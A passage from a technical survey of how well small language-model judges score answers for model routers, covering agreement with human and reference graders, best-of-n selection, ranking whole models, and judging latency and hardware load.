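| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning (3.8B) | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.22 | 0.32 |
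| Phi-4 (14B) | No | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | No | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | −0.03 | 0.05 |

Phi-4, the most accurate judge with an answer key, came ninth of 16 on MT-Bench. Phi-4-Reasoning, which shares its base model, came first.

With only 80 conversations, the correlations are rough estimates. A correlation of 0.57 has a 95% interval of about 0.39 to 0.71, and one of 0.21 has an interval of about −0.01 to 0.42. Each published figure averages four correlations, one for each pairing of a reference judge with a student. Averaging should narrow the intervals somewhat, but the four correlations are far from independent because they all use the same 80 questions. This is too little data to rank the top three or four judges, or to tell whether Phi-4's scores are related to the reference scores at all.

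The simpler agreement rates would not have shown this. When the researchers reduced each rating to "4 or higher" or "below 4", Phi-4 matched the reference judges 72% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B matched them 70% of the time despite a Spearman correlation of 0.02, because it gave most responses similar scores. Kappa was 0.04 for Phi-4 and 0.02 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The paper concludes that right-or-wrong judging and open-ended scoring draw on different abilities. The SummEval results complicate this, since SummEval is also open-ended and Phi-4 came first on it. Across the 16 judges, accuracy with an answer key correlated more strongly with performance on SummEval (0.84) than on MT-Bench (0.61). Whether a model has a thinking mode explains the MT-Bench ranking better. The top seven judges all have one, and the only thinking model below them is the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B. A judge can check a summary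 against the article in the prompt, but it has to work through the maths and coding problems in MT-Bench to check their solutions. Jayarao and colleagues also found gains from thinking on RewardBench.

Thinking models might also score well on MT-Bench because they resemble the reference judges. The test measures how closely a small judge agrees with two large models, which could share habits that human graders lack. SummEval avoids this problem by using human scores, but the best small judges reached a correlation of only about 0.5 with them. They did best on coherence and worst on fluency, where the top five had correlations of 0.36 to 0.42.

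### How closely judges match people

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), an early test, found that a judge can be poor at grading single answers and still rank models well. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, then eleven language models and two text-matching rules marked the answers using a list of accepted ones. The paper measured agreement with human graders by Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Llama-3-70B reached 0.88, Llama-3.1-8B 0.77 and Mistral-7B 0.66. Human graders reached 0.96 when compared with the majority verdict of a human panel.

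Yet Mistral-7B ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. A rule that only checked whether an accepted answer appeared in the response reached 0.99.

The paper's own model of leniency helps explain this. It assumes that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P, and otherwise says "correct" with probability L. The judge then accepts right answers at a rate of P + (1 − P)L and wrong ones at a rate of (1 − P)L. A model that is right a fraction q of the time gets an average score of

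(1 − P)L + P × q

Leniency (L) only adds a constant to a model's score, and P is the slope of that score against true accuracy. For Mistral-7B as judge, P was 0.70 and L was 0.87. By this estimate, it accepted about 26% of wrong answers, but a model's score still rose by 0.70 for each unit of true accuracy. The ranking of models stays the same as long as P and L are the same for every model.

Ranking these nine models was fairly easy, because they ranged from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo. A router often has to separate arms that are much closer in quality. Some judges also made basic mistakes. Llama-2-70B, for example, accepted a significant number of responses that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure", even though its agreement with people on real answers was fairly high. Longer instructions lowered the weaker judges' agreement with people, while the strongest judges improved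 slightly.

Newer small judges come closer to people on single answers. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 judges with human experts on 1,994 answers from question-answering systems, most of which had documents to draw on. Three experts and each of the judges graded every answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. Each judge's kappa is its average agreement with the three experts.

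| Judge | Parameters (billions) | Kappa against people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 70 | 0.811 |
| One expert against another | – | 0.801 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.798 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 | 0.790 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 12 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 4 | 0.749 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.730 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 0.728 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 0.719 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 0.681 |
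| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 0.626 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 0.532 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 0.005 |

Several judges that fit on one GPU matched or beat GPT-4o. Llama-3.2-1B's grades had a Pearson correlation of only 0.02 with the experts' grades. Gemma-3-1B reached 0.56, so small size alone doesn't explain Llama's failure. The low correlation makes it less likely that the router of Chu and colleagues learned much from Llama-3.2-1B's grades, though a different prompt and task could change the result.

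Han and colleagues prefer kappa to correlation because a judge can match the experts' ordering perfectly and still score too harshly. This is a good reason when grading a single model, but constant harshness cancels out when a router compares plain averages, so kappa can understate a judge's usefulness for routing.

Agreement between people is also a baseline for interpreting these numbers. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 tasks in law and finance. For each task, an expert wrote 10 to 30 specific criteria, and a judge decides whether a response meets each one. On 101 tasks, the researchers compared three judges with two experts.

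| Judge | Average kappa against experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| One expert against the other | 0.589 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

A kappa of 0.60 equals the agreement between professionals in the study by Akyürek and colleagues, but it would have been among the lower scores in *Judge's Verdict*. The study used o4-mini as its judge because it cost less than GPT-4.1 and agreed with the experts just as well.

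All three are hosted models, so the test provides little evidence about local judges. It does suggest that a cheap judge can handle difficult subjects once someone has broken the task into narrow questions. A live router has no expert-written criteria for a new request, and a judge that had to write its own might do much worse.

### What size, generation and task explain

The Qwen 3 models give the clearest comparison by size because they belong to one generation. With an answer key and 10 tokens, their accuracy in *SLMJury* rises from 67.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 84.1% at 1.7 billion and 87.6% at 4 billion, but by only another 1.9 points at 14 billion. Han and colleagues found a similar levelling off at larger sizes, where Llama-3.1-405B agreed with people no better than Llama-3.1-70B did.

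A judge's size seems to matter more when it has no answer key. On MT-Bench, the correlation rises from 0.43 for Qwen3-4B to 0.55 for Qwen3-14B, although 80 conversations are too few to establish that difference. On RewardBench, Qwen3-4B with thinking scores 12 points higher than Qwen3-1.7B.

A newer model can outperform an older one with several times as many parameters. In the 10-token test, with thinking off, Qwen 3 models beat Qwen 2.5 models of similar size by 10 to 12 points, and Qwen3-1.7B beat Qwen2.5-7B by almost 7 points. Most of that 7-point gap came from the science and common-sense questions, since Qwen2.5-7B was already about 96% accurate on maths. When both models could reason at length, Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better.

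Newer models aren't always better judges. Han and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.811 for Llama-3-70B, 0.798 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.786 for Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-5-chat scored 0.720, below GPT-4.1's 0.792. Developers mostly aim to improve a model's own answers, which may not bring its grades closer to human grades. Operators should therefore test a new judge before switching to it.

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes the training of Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss research institutions. In one stage, the models learned from existing answers that Qwen3-235B had rated for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. In another, the smaller, newer Qwen3.6-27B scored new answers as the model produced them, much as a router's judge does, but rated only their helpfulness.

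The choice suggests that a judge with about a ninth of the parameters was good enough for training, but it does not show how closely the two models' scores agree. The smaller judge needs much less memory but not necessarily less computation, because Qwen3-235B uses only about 22 billion parameters for each token. At 27 billion parameters, the smaller judge is cheap but not small by the definition used here.

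To justify using a single rating, Xu and colleagues compared the four ratings that Qwen3-235B had given to answers on 60,829 prompts. They first subtracted each prompt's average and each model's average, so that easy prompts and strong models could not inflate the agreement. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.75, which they consider high enough to keep only the helpfulness rating. This supports using a simpler rubric to compare individual answers, as their training requires. A router compares the models' averages, which this calculation removes, so an operator would have to check separately that helpfulness alone ranks the models in the same order.

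The task makes the largest difference to how well a small judge performs. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B were both 98% accurate on GSM8K maths problems when shown the answer, but their correlations with the large judges on MT-Bench were 0.21 and 0.05. For a router that grades open-ended answers without a key, results on MT-Bench and RewardBench are a better guide than accuracy near 90% on questions with known answers. Both sets of results support using a judge that reasons before it scores.

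## Studies of whether a judge picks the right answer to a given prompt

A judge's scores can correlate strongly with reference scores across a benchmark and still be useless for choosing between two answers to the same prompt, because part of the agreement reflects which prompts are hard. The MT-Bench correlations in *SLMJury* don't test whether a judge can make this choice, because each covers one student's answers to 80 different questions.

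Best-of-n selection tests whether a judge picks the right answer to a given prompt. A system generates n answers, a judge scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much a judge improves this choice.

### Four similar answers to each of 5,000 prompts

The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four candidate answers. Three came from Llama-3.3-70B, one of them with different instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model with 405 billion parameters. GPT-5 gave each answer a separate score from 0 to 100, without an explanation. Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores in the dataset.

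The global correlation was 0.47, which a developer might accept as a sign that the judge works. The within-prompt correlation, which leaves out each prompt's average, was only 0.27. GPT-5's choices achieved 21% of the gain that perfect selection offers over random choice (the recovery rate). GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

Landesberg explains the gap with an example in which four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Always picking the best answer gives a quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system picks at random and averages 0.74, which is a recovery rate of zero. To extend the example, suppose a second prompt has four answers whose true qualities are each 0.60 lower, and the judge scores every answer to the first prompt 0.8 and every answer to the second 0.2. The global correlation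 is then 0.96, even though the judge's scores don't distinguish between the answers to either prompt.

The real scores had a similar structure. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's. Differences between answers to the same prompt made up the other 19% and 26%. These shares determine how much each kind of agreement adds to the global correlation:

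global correlation = √(0.81 × 0.74) × between-prompt correlation + √(0.19 × 0.26) × within-prompt correlation

The within-prompt correlation is 0.27, so the second term is only 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about the prompts, so a judge that could not compare answers to the same prompt could still have had a global correlation of 0.41.

Tied scores made it harder to pick the best answer. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score. Landesberg shows that if scores and qualities were normally distributed, without ties, the recovery rate would equal the within-prompt correlation, so it would be 27% here instead of 21%.

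The number of score levels doesn't seem to be the main cause of the ties. When Landesberg simulated a judge with a fixed amount of noise, limiting it to 20 levels lowered the recovery rate only from 57.6% to 54.9%. GPT-5 probably gave most answers the same few scores out of the 20 available. Averaging over the judge's score probabilities, as Wang, Zhang and Choi did, might break many of these ties, but Landesberg did not test that.

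The results also depend on how similar the candidates are. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the global correlation rose to 0.82 and the recovery rate to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the four similar answers. A router's arms usually differ more than three samples from one model do, but much less than a good model differs from a deliberately unhelpful one.

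### Comparing two answers directly

On 7,000 pairs of answers, Landesberg tested whether GPT-5 would choose better if it compared the two answers directly. Separate scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs and had a recovery rate of 21.1%. With direct comparison, ties fell to 3.9% and the recovery rate rose to 61.2%. (The pairs included 500 easy ones with an unhelpful answer, which raise the recovery rates.)

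Much of the gain came from pairs of answers to which GPT-5 had given equal scores when rating them separately. The reference scores favoured one answer in 3,662 of these pairs. When GPT-5 compared the answers in those 3,662 pairs directly, it chose one in 97.9% of them, with 78.5% accuracy.

The advantage of pairwise judging disappeared when judges compared all six pairs among four answers. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery rate was 12.3% with pairwise comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. The comparisons also used 2.4 times as many tokens. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's recovery rate was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores. These samples are too small to show that pairwise judging is worse with four answers, but it showed no benefit that would justify the extra tokens.

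GPT-5's 79.8% is also hard to reconcile with its 21% in the main benchmark, where it likewise scored four answers separately. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The two tests may have used different reference scores, and it is unclear where the main benchmark's came from. An appendix implies that they came from people. But the reference scores came from GPT-5 in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), an earlier project with 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and the same kinds of answers. If Landesberg reused those scores, the main benchmark compared GPT-5 with its own earlier scores. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of GPT-5's skill, but the calculation of how prompt averages inflate a global correlation holds for any judge.

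### Cheap judges and stronger references

Landesberg repeated the test with other judges, five of which scored answers to the same 500 prompts. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 provided the reference scores, and the judges were GPT-5-mini, at a seventh of the cost of GPT-5.2, and GPT-4.1-nano, at a thirty-fifth.

| Judge | Reference | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
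| GPT-5.2 | Stored scores | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Stored scores | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Stored scores | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Stored scores | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Stored scores | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.2 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 2% |

The within-prompt correlation was lower than the global one for every judge. GPT-5-mini's choices achieved only about half of the possible gain, although its global correlation of 0.84 suggests that it could nearly replace GPT-5.2. GPT-4.1-nano's choices were barely better than random.

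Landesberg doesn't report the number of prompts or a margin of error for the last two rows, so GPT-4.1-nano's 2% may partly reflect chance. It is much lower than the model's within-prompt correlation of 0.29 would suggest, but the two measures can differ widely. Suppose four answers have qualities of 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and a judge scores them 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. The correlation is 0.73 because the judge gives the worst answer the lowest score. But the judge picks one of the 0.6 answers, which is no better than choosing at random would do on average. Its scores could still train a router to avoid an arm that often gives the worst answer.

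The results in the first five rows may favour OpenAI's models if the stored scores came from GPT-5. Llama-3.3-70B mostly judged its own answers, which may have affected its result. None of the seven models is a small local judge as defined here, since Llama has 70 billion parameters and the others are hosted.

In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared ten local judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters, most of them trained specifically for judging. For each maths, coding or instruction-following prompt, each judge chose among ten answers from one model. One was the model's default answer, which it produces by taking the most likely token at every step.

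Each judge's score is its gain over the default answer, scaled so that the default scores 0 and perfect selection scores 1. Random choice scored −0.193, so (score + 0.193) / 1.193 gives an approximate recovery rate. The last column, which is not in the paper, uses this conversion.

| Judge | Parameters (billions) | Score | Approximate recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic | 70 | 0.177 | 31% |
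| SFR-Judge | 70 | 0.171 | 31% |
| Skywork-Critic | 8 | 0.039 | 19% |
| SFR-Judge | 8 | 0.035 | 19% |
| SFR-Judge | 12 | 0.013 | 17% |
| Default answer, no judge | – | 0 | 16% |
| Prometheus-2 | 7 | −0.107 | 7% |

The best small judges barely improved on the default answer, and Prometheus-2 did worse than using no judge. Small judges could help large models with instruction following, but not with maths or coding.

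On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge was only 4 points less accurate than the 70-billion-parameter version. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because the answers in each pair come from different models, so a judge can often pick the right one by style, such as formatting. Ten answers from one model offer fewer such clues. A router's answers also come from different models, so its judge could use style too, but this could bias it toward particular models (arm bias).

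### Ranking whole models

Small judges look much better when the task is to rank models. *RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.965 between human preferences and the ranking produced by Gemma-2-2B, a judge with about 2 billion parameters. The judge scored the answers of 12 language models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemma-2B, to 1,024 real user requests from the WildBench benchmark. The researchers ranked the models by average score and compared this ranking with the models' ratings from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Swapping five pairs of neighbours in a ranking of 12 models would produce the same correlation.

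For each prompt, GPT-4o, a stronger model than the judge, wrote five to ten yes/no questions, such as whether the response contains a particular correct date. The judge, Gemma-2-2B, answered each question separately, and its probabilities of "yes" determined the score. Wei and colleagues also tested the judge on single pairs of answers from MT-Bench, where people had chosen the better answer or declared a tie.

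| How Gemma-2-2B scored answers | Same verdict as people on a pair of answers | Correlation with people's ranking of 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation, then score | 37.9% | 0.818 |
| Score only | 39.2% | 0.888 |
| Checklist from GPT-4o | 57.9% | 0.965 |

Random verdicts would agree with human verdicts on 33.3% of pairs, and people agreed with one another on about 65%. Without a checklist, Gemma-2-2B was only slightly better than chance on individual pairs, but it ranked the models fairly well.

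Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose one model's answers are better than another's by 0.05 on every prompt, and the judge's scores have noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. On a single prompt, the better answer gets the higher score about 56% of the time. Over 1,024 prompts, the standard error of the difference between the two averages falls to 0.011, so the better model almost always gets the higher average.

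Wei and colleagues also made the ranking easier by choosing models whose Arena ratings had non-overlapping 95% intervals. This made the human ranking reliable but left out models too close for people to separate.

Landesberg and Narayan found a similar contrast with five systems built on Llama models. They used GPT-5's scores on 5% of the answers to correct a cheap judge's scores, and the corrected averages put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order. Four of the ten pairs were easier to order because they included a deliberately unhelpful system. Even the corrected scores overrated that system's answers by 0.31 on average. Its answers were bad enough that it was still ranked correctly, but an error of that size in scoring one of two closely matched arms would reverse their order.

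Averaging also can't help a judge whose scores are unrelated to quality or favour the weaker models. Llama-3.2-1B, the judge in Chu and colleagues' router, ranked the 12 models with a correlation of −0.357 even with checklists. The correlation rose to 0.846 only after Wei and colleagues trained a second program on existing grades to turn the judge's checklist answers into scores.

Checklists would be expensive for a router. The WildBench checklists cost $2.87 in total, or about $0.003 per prompt, which is about six times the average cost of a Mistral-Large request in the ParetoBandit tests. A benchmark can reuse a checklist for every model it tests, but most live requests are new and would each need their own. GPT-4o also had a reference response to work from when it wrote the checklist questions, and a live router wouldn't have one.

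### Research agents with a planted flaw

Some routers choose between agents that search, use tools and write a report. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice mistakes in this kind of work. They used a language model to add one flaw to each of a set of agpre-existing agent runs and reports, such as a fabricated finding or a citation that doesn't support its claim, and human annotators checked the results. For each of the 472 resulting pairs, a judge succeeded only if it scored the original strictly higher than the flawed version.

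| Judge | Flaws in reasoning | Flaws in tool use | Flaws in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 3.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.1% | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |

Ties counted as failures, so the lowest figures probably mean the judge usually gave both versions the same score. Qwen3-8B ranked the original higher for only one of the 140 flaws in reasoning. Its scores would therefore barely help a router avoid an agent that often makes such mistakes.

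Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it judged smaller pieces. Its accuracy on flaws in reasoning rose from 0.7% to 20.0% when it scored only the step that differed, together with the steps before it. For reports, judging short passages raised its accuracy from 14.5% to 34.0%. A live judge wouldn't know where the flaw was, so it would have to score every step or passage.

Another test, best-of-n selection, required the original to score higher than all of four to seven flawed versions. Judges did worse on this than on single pairs, particularly with full runs, because one overrated flawed version is enough to cause a failure.

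### What routing requires

Routing falls between best-of-n selection and ranking whole models. A router has to identify which arm does best on average for each kind of request, not which of several finished answers is best, so some of the noise in individual scores cancels out.

A judge with a weak within-prompt correlation can still be useful, but the router will learn more slowly. If the judge has no arm bias, its errors average out, and the router's features account for differences between prompts, the router needs about 1/ρ² times as many scores from a judge with a within-prompt correlation of ρ as from the reference judge to separate two arms. By this estimate, which is not in Landesberg's paper, a router would need about 3.4 times as many scores from GPT-5-mini as from GPT-5.2, and about 12 times as many from GPT-4.1-nano.

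A contextual router needs more than a correct ranking of whole models. Suppose arm 1 is better at writing code by 0.10, arm 2 is better at writing letters by 0.10, and users ask for code and letters equally often. The two arms have the same overall average, but sending each request to the right arm raises the average score by 0.05 compared with always using one of them. Now suppose the judge overrates arm 2's code by 0.15 and underrates its letters by 0.15. These errors cancel in the averages, so the judge still correctly rates the arms as equal overall, but a router that learns from the judge's scores will send both kinds of request to the wrong arm.

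Learning about each kind of request separately also takes more data. If telling two arms apart takes 50 scores per arm, as in the earlier example, a router that learns about 20 kinds of request needs about 1,000 scores per arm. It would need fewer if its features let it apply what it learns about one kind to similar kinds.

The three judges in Taberner-Miller's experiment ranked the models identically, yet two judges often disagreed about which model had answered a particular prompt best. Neither result shows whether they would choose the same model for each kind of prompt. To find out, an operator could run every candidate model on a sample of prompts, group the prompts by kind and average each judge's scores for each model within each group. The operator could then take the model the small judge scored highest in each group and use the reference judge's averages to calculate the recovery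 rate of those picks. Landesberg recommends global measures for comparing models and within-prompt measures for choosing answers, but does not propose a measure for choosing a model for each kind of prompt.

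## Measured judging time and reports from running systems

A judge that ranks the arms correctly is of little use to a live router if it can't keep up with the traffic. Judging time depends mostly on how much text the judge generates.

A language model judge processes its whole prompt, which contains the instructions, the user's request and the answer, in one pass. It then generates the verdict one token at a time, with another pass for each token. Generation is slow because the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory on every pass. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 18 GB at two bytes per parameter, and an Nvidia A40 GPU reads about 700 GB per second, so each token takes at least 26 milliseconds.

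*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) timed both stages on an A40, using Qwen 3.5 models that answered medical exam questions one at a time. It estimates total time as the reading time plus the number of tokens written times the time per token. The last three columns of the table show the totals this formula gives for verdicts of different lengths.

| Parameters (billions) | Reading the prompt | Writing one token | One-token verdict | Ten-token verdict | 500-token verdict |
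|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 ms | 7.9 ms | 52 ms | 123 ms | 4.0 s |
| 4 | 83 ms | 17.1 ms | 100 ms | 254 ms | 8.7 s |
| 9 | 104 ms | 30.5 ms | 134 ms | 409 ms | 15.3 s |

A few paragraphs of reasoning make the 4-billion-parameter model's verdict 34 times slower than a ten-token one. Models trained to reason often write much more. When the same model reasoned before answering the exam questions, it wrote 4,723 tokens on average and took 81 seconds. At the 8,192-token limit in *SLMJury*, one verdict could take it 140 seconds. A judge whose score is its probability of "yes" doesn't have to write anything, because the reading pass ends by computing the probabilities for the first new token.

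A real judge would need more reading time than the table shows, because it would have to read the question, the answer and its instructions. The exam questions averaged 225 tokens, and the 4-billion-parameter model's direct answers averaged 565. Reading an answer still takes far less time than writing it, which took this model almost 10 seconds.

Speed has a price in accuracy, since thinking raised small judges' accuracy by about 10 points when they had no answer key.

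### Timings of small judges

Chu and colleagues report that their Llama-3.2-1B judge took 64 milliseconds on average and 115 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. They don't give the hardware or the verdict's length. A 2-billion-parameter model on an A40 GPU takes 44 milliseconds just to process a short question, so the judge probably generated only a few tokens, unless its GPU was much faster than an A40.

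The paper's headline figure for an average search call through its router is 431 milliseconds (its results for the four load patterns average 442), so a verdict takes about 15% as long as a search. But Tavily, the fastest provider, typically took under 80 milliseconds once the connection was warm, not much longer than the verdict.

The routing step is much faster than the judge. Taberner-Miller measured 9.8 milliseconds per decision for ParetoBandit on one core of an Apple processor, about 98% of it spent turning the prompt into numbers. Choosing a model and later updating its record took a total of 43 microseconds. The judge is therefore the slowest part of the learning loop, apart from the answer itself. The language models in Taberner-Miller's timing tests took between 2.6 and 10 seconds to produce a complete answer.

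On older hardware, a model of 3 to 4 billion parameters can take about a second to write even a short label. Johnson and Lee (2026), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing*, ran several on a Tesla T4 with weights compressed to 4 bits. The models sorted prompts into six types instead of grading answers, but like a judge, they produced a short JSON record with a label and a confidence. Qwen-2.5-3B took a median of 1,088 milliseconds, and Phi-4-mini took 977 in another test.

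Phi-3.5-mini, which is about the same size as Phi-4-mini, took 5,772 milliseconds. It may have kept writing after the label until it reached the 128-token limit. Writing a confidence score also wasted time, because Qwen-2.5-3B gave 1.0 for all 60 prompts, including the 13 it got wrong.

*Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that helps PayPal decide which recorded coding sessions to use for training a model. The judge is a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. It generates no text because a small added output layer assigns a probability to each allowed answer. On one A100 GPU, it answered three questions about a session in a median of 176 milliseconds. A version with 27 billion parameters, spread over three A100s, took 596 milliseconds. A test on 200 sessions was too small to show which of the two was more accurate.

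A router's judge would probably take longer than PayPal's 176 milliseconds, because it has to read the whole answer, while PayPal's judge reads a short summary of each session, with counts of turns, tool calls and errors. The 176 milliseconds also cover only the work on the server. The program that sent the sessions over the network waited about 1.1 seconds for each one, or 1.6 seconds with the larger version. Weng and colleagues expect that batching and running that program closer to the server would remove most of this overhead.

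The frontier model that previously did the job took 1.77 seconds per session, overhead included, so in practice the larger version was hardly faster. But judging 1,000 sessions cost about $0.06 with the smaller version and $6.30 with the frontier model.

Judges that read or write long texts take seconds or minutes. *TRACE* (2026) reports about 4 seconds per sample for a judge with 7 billion parameters on an A100, and calls running it without a GPU impractical. In *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B graded solutions step by step on an H100, which is faster than an A100, and averaged 3.6 minutes per question. The smaller model that wrote the solutions took 3.0 minutes on a slower GPU. In *Taming Scylla* (2026), an agent finished a trivial coding task in 25 to 41 seconds, and three judges then took 128 to 178 seconds to evaluate the result.

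These studies don't include a judge with 14 billion parameters, the size that did best in *SLMJury*. Scaling up the 9-billion-parameter model's timings gives an estimate of roughly 47 milliseconds per token on an A40, and about 0.6 seconds for a ten-token verdict, including the time to read the prompt.

### Grading before or after the reply

An operator can run the judge before or after the user sees the answer. A cascade such as FrugalGPT has to run it before, because the score decides whether a stronger model should answer instead. This adds much more to the user's wait than the judging time, because chat services usually display an answer as the model writes it, but the judge needs the finished text. In one of Taberner-Miller's timing tests, Llama-3.1-8B began its answer after 0.6 seconds and finished after 10. If a 64-millisecond judge had to approve that answer first, the user would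 wait 10 seconds to see any text instead of 0.6.

Alkiek and colleagues check a model's quick answers without a separate judge. They fine-tune the answering model and fit a simple classifier to its internal state at the end of an answer. The classifier estimates whether the answer is correct and adds no measurable delay. If it rejects a quick answer, the model tries again with reasoning. On the medical questions, this method reached 85.7% accuracy in an average of 33 seconds, compared with 86.2% in 81 seconds when the model always reasoned. The method requires access to the model's internal state, which commercial services don't normally provide.

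A router that uses scores only for learning can send each answer at once and grade it later, as ParetoBandit's design allows. The user doesn't wait for the judge, but the router has to make its next decisions without the new score. At 100 requests a second, about 6 more requests arrive during a 64-millisecond verdict, and about 865 arrive during a 500-token verdict from the 4-billion-parameter model. The judge also can't start until the answer is finished. If answers take 7 seconds, 700 requests arrive in that time, and a 64-millisecond verdict adds only about 1% to the delay.

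Late scores can make a router send too many requests to one arm. LinUCB's uncertainty bonus for an arm shrinks only when a score arrives. In the earlier toy example, the router picked arm 2 because that arm had handled only three requests. It would keep picking arm 2 for every similar request until the first new score arrived, which could mean hundreds of requests on a busy service.

ParetoBandit also adds a late score at full weight, as if the answer were new. This is harmless when the delay is a few seconds. If scores arrive hours later and a provider has changed its model in the meantime, the router will treat the old version's performance as current.

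### The load on the judge's hardware

Grading after the reply still takes computing capacity. The average number of judgments in progress equals the number of requests per second times the seconds per judgment. At 100 requests a second and 64 milliseconds per judgment, an average of 6.4 judgments are in progress. If each GPU handled one judgment at a time, the operator would need at least seven GPUs, and more for busy periods.

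One GPU can usually do better than this by processing several prompts together, because it then fetches the weights once for the whole group. Each verdict may take longer, though. Alkiek et al. and Weng et al. both sent one request at a time, so their timings don't measure how much batching would help.

The next table gives the same calculation for other judges at 100 requests a second, assuming that load doesn't change the time per verdict.

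| Judge | Time per verdict | In progress, grading every answer | In progress, grading one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, hardware not stated | 64 ms | 6.4 | 0.64 |
| PayPal's 4B judge, A100, server time | 176 ms | 18 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B writing a JSON label, T4 | 1.09 s | 109 | 11 |
| 7B judge, A100 | 4 s | 400 | 40 |
| 4B model writing 500 tokens, A40 | 8.7 s | 865 | 87 |

Grading one request in ten cuts the judge's load by a factor of ten, but the router learns ten times more slowly. On a busy service, this may hardly matter. The earlier example needed 100 scores, 50 per arm, to tell two arms apart. At 100 requests a second, split evenly between the arms, those scores take 1 second to collect if the judge grades everything and 10 seconds if it grades a tenth. At one request a minute, they take 100 minutes if it grades everything and almost 17 hours if it grades a tenth. A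 quiet service should therefore grade every answer, and it will usually have the capacity.

The loss in quality depends on the number of requests, not on elapsed time. The formula for the long-run minimum implies that a router that receives every score sends about 124 of its first 10,000 requests to the weaker arm, while one that receives a tenth of the scores sends about 930. The operator could avoid much of this loss by deciding in advance which requests to grade, so that the router explores only on those and sends the rest to the arm with the best estimated score.

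The graded requests should be a random sample. If the system skips long answers to save time, for example, it will judge a wordy model only by its short answers.

Some developers avoid running a model for every verdict by turning the judge into an ordinary program.

### Judges in running systems

*An Alternative LLM-as-a-Judge Local Pipeline for Better Stability and Batch Scaling* (Ralev, 2026) describes a local judge that decides whether a new question means the same as an earlier one, so that a cache can reuse the stored answer instead of calling a model again. At first, the judge wrote its decision as JSON, and small formatting errors could break a run. The same pair of questions could also get different labels depending on which other pairs were in the batch.

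In the version described in March 2026, the program counts a match if the judge assigns a higher probability to "yes" than to "no". Ralev reports fewer failed runs, consistent labels for repeated pairs and lower latency, but gives no times in seconds. The pipeline evaluates pairs in large batches and doesn't handle live requests.

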